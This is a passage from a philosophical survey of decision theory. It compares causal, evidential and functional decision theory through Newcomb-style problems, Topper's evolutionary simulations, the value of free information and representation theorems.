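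The philosopher Edward McClennen would start from the moment when you actually made a resolution. Greene objects, as one can to Gauthier's condition, that this doesn't help people who had no warning. Christopher Meacham avoids this by going back to your "initial credences", the probabilities you would have had before getting any evidence at all, and asking which strategy you would have bound yourself to. But for a causal decision theorist, the best strategy depends on whether the predictor has already made her forecast. Let *t* be the probability that she hasn't. Binding yourself to take one box gains you $979,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses you $1,000 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if

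$$t\times\$979{,}000>(1-t)\times\$1{,}000,\quad\text{so}\quad t>0.102\%$$

Greene gives a threshold of 0.1% for a nearly perfect predictor. To set *t*, someone with no evidence would have to say how likely it is that she is living before noon on 1 July 2017, and Greene doubts that there is any fact about what her answer should be. He mentions FDT as a possible solution, since it replaces causes and times with the logical consequences of your decision function. FDT does remove the need for *t*, but choosing the starting point this way assumes the part of FDT that causal decision theorists reject.

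### What people win and what they could expect to win

Comparing actual winnings favors lucky agents, such as a gambler who stakes his house on a roulette number and wins. Comparing expected winnings removes the luck, but you need probabilities to calculate them.

Greene points out that Nozick's original story doesn't specify the predictor's actual success rate. Nozick says only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor, so nobody can infer from the story that one-boxers actually end up richer. To fill the gap, Greene imagines many repetitions in which the real chances match what you believe and averages the payoffs.

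This part can be neutral if it compares the winnings of each theory's followers. Causal decision theorists agree that a follower of FDT who meets the 99% accurate predictor will find a full box 99% of the time. They would disagree only if someone used that 99% as the probability that the box is full when calculating the value of the act. Expected winnings are also easier to work out for theories than for acts in cases like Death in Damascus, where, as Greene notes, the apparent consequences of each act keep changing as you deliberate. If you compare theories, you can observe that nearly everyone dies except those who buy the unpredictable coin, half of whom survive.

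Greene also assumes that people can calculate without limit. He accepts that one can instead study which theory works best for people with limited time and ability, but the answer could be different.

### Breeding decision theories

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, specifies all of these settings in a simulation. Followers of different theories play a game many times. He then copies 1% of the population, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. Another 0.1% switch theories at random. He hopes the simulation will settle the philosophers' dispute empirically.

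One of Topper's games is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of CDT followers, who always defect, unconditional cooperators, and FDT followers. Before choosing, each player sees a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT followers work out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT follower. His formulas give these averages for the first generation.

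| Opponent | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 9.85 | 10.00 |
| Follower of FDT | 6.70 | 4.30 |
| All three equally often | 6.80 | 6.10 |

FDT's followers then take over the population. They also take over when Topper draws the payoffs at random, and when the signal is only about 65% accurate. When its accuracy is 60% or below, they defect like everyone else and the two theories do equally well. If CDT's followers start with a large majority, FDT's followers win only because of the random changes of type. Without these changes, the ratio stays at about nine to one.

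FDT's advantage in the table comes from its followers recognising each other and cooperating. They do slightly worse against both other types and much better against each other. A program with no decision theory would earn the same if it cooperated whenever it saw its own kind's signal. So would followers of EDT if they treated their own choice as evidence of what similar players would do. A commenter on the forum post *FDT in an evolutionary environment* complains that Topper compares FDT only with CDT, not with EDT.

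The simulation also contains no impostors. Suppose a mutant gave off the same signals as FDT's followers but always defected. It would average 4 against CDT's followers, 10 against unconditional cooperators and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against FDT's followers. Its overall average of 7.8 would be higher than any other type's, and it would spread until FDT's followers stopped trusting the signal. Topper's result therefore depends on assuming that every type is equally easy to read. He may be right that people are partly transparent to one another and that AI systems might read each other's code, but some people also lie about what they will do.

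For the transparent Newcomb problem, Topper has 3,000 players, half of each theory, meet a 99% accurate predictor who puts either 10,000 or nothing beside a box of 1,000. FDT's followers average 9,910 and CDT's average 1,100, so FDT takes over quickly. With a high prize *H*, a low prize *L* and an accuracy of *p*, his formulas imply that FDT's followers leave the low prize behind only when

$$p>\frac{H}{2H-L}$$

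Here the accuracy threshold is about 52.6%, but it approaches 100% as the two prizes become equal. When Topper drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT took over quickly in three of six runs. How often FDT wins therefore depends on the distribution he drew them from.

Topper's simulation adds reproduction to Greene's experiment on theories. Topper assigns each player a theory before the predictor looks, counts everyone's winnings, whether they find an empty box or a full one, and uses the totals to determine who survives. A causal decision theorist would have forecast the result. She can add that if the computer copied only players who had just seen two full boxes, according to how much they took, those who took both would spread. Like Greene's experiment, the simulation supports FDT only as an answer to the question of what kind of agent to be.

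In Topper's other game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the best guess is two thirds of the average. A third of the players guess at random. Topper has CDT's followers predict the average from only the random players and FDT's followers, because he assumes that a follower of CDT can't infer anything from her own guess about what others like her will do. Nobody should grant that assumption. Under it, CDT's followers guess 23.68 in the first round, while FDT's followers guess 21.05, which is exactly right.

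But CDT only forbids treating your choice as if it affected things it doesn't cause. You may still predict other people, including people who reason as you do. If CDT's followers expected everyone except the random players to guess *x*, they would look for the number satisfying

$$x=\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{50+2x}{3},\quad\text{so}\quad x=20$$

If FDT's followers did the same, both would correctly guess 20, and FDT's advantage would disappear. Topper admits that his model of CDT's followers in this game is "perhaps rather shallow".

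### Should free information ever hurt?

Some tests don't require anyone to compare the winnings of different people. One is that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for receiving free information. Suppose you win $100 for guessing how a fair coin landed. Your guess is worth $50 if you can't see the coin and $100 if you can. In general, let *e* be what you might see and *U*(*a* | *e*) the value of act *a* once you have seen it. Then

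$$\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,U(a\mid e)\ \le\ \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a\mid e)$$

The left side is the value of choosing without looking, and the right side is the value of looking first. Choosing separately for each thing you might see can't be worse than making one choice for all of them.

For a follower of CDT, this holds if looking doesn't affect what others do and her later choice won't be evidence about the state of the world. Someone who expects to buy one of the seller's two boxes doesn't meet the second condition, so the formula doesn't protect her. A follower of EDT fails the test in the transparent Newcomb problem, where she would pay up to $979,000 before the forecast for a blindfold.

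Lewis accused EDT of commending "the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right, but they think Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because FDT and other theories agree with EDT there. They rely instead on the example of the prisoner who pays for a red light.

FDT passes the test for a different reason than CDT does. Its followers choose among policies, and being able to look only gives them more policies to choose from, because they can still act the same way whatever they see. The best available policy therefore can't get worse, as long as forecasts depend on their policy and not on whether they looked. Passing the test doesn't guarantee high earnings, since CDT's followers average $11,000 whether or not they can see inside the boxes.

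The test gives both sides a reason to doubt EDT, but it doesn't decide between CDT and FDT, even in the case that seems to separate them, where a blackmailer writes only to people she expects to pay. Before she makes her prediction, a follower of CDT would pay almost $1,000 to have her letters returned unread, while a follower of FDT wouldn't need to. But a causal decision theorist will deny that the letter is free information, since arranging not to read it changes what the blackmailer does, and may also say that FDT's followers are safe from harmful information only because they are willing to disregard it, as when they see a bomb in the left-hand box and take that box anyway.

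### Deriving the theory from rules about preference

Philosophers also defend decision theories with representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler rules about preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these in 1947. It concerns lotteries, which give you each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its first three rules are that you can compare any two lotteries, that your preferences don't run in a circle, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which you prefer. The fourth is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If your preferences obey these rules, you rank lotteries as if by expected utility.

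That theorem doesn't settle the choice between CDT and FDT, because it takes the probabilities as given. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is a lottery with a 99% chance of $1,000,000 under FDT, but only a 1% chance under CDT for someone who expects to take both boxes. Each theory can satisfy all the rules once it assigns a lottery to each act.

James Joyce's theorem, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, bears more directly on the dispute because it covers what an agent believes when she supposes that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the theorem can easily be adapted to FDT by having the agent suppose instead that FDT recommends the act. Schwarz doubts this, and says FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem.

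One condition of Joyce's theorem is that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under the supposition. Schwarz doubts that they do when the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The other condition is that an act is certain to occur on the supposition used to evaluate it. If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of writing to someone who would refuse, then on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, the chance that you get a letter and refuse it is only 0.09%, not the 100% the theorem requires.

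These problems may have solutions. Kocurek's way of avoiding impossible suppositions would solve the first for most people. And if the options are policies, such as "refuse if a letter arrives", then on the supposition that FDT recommends a policy, you are certain to have it, even if no letter comes. But a theorem about policies would rank policies, and a causal decision theorist could accept that ranking while denying that it determines what she should do with the letter in her hand.

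Schwarz doesn't think FDT needs a representation theorem, but he would like its defenders to say which of CDT's rules for preference they reject. FDT's conflict with MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs suggests one. Followers of FDT prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, but they leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem. So they have to reject any rule that requires you to prefer one act to another when you know what each will produce and prefer the first act's outcome.
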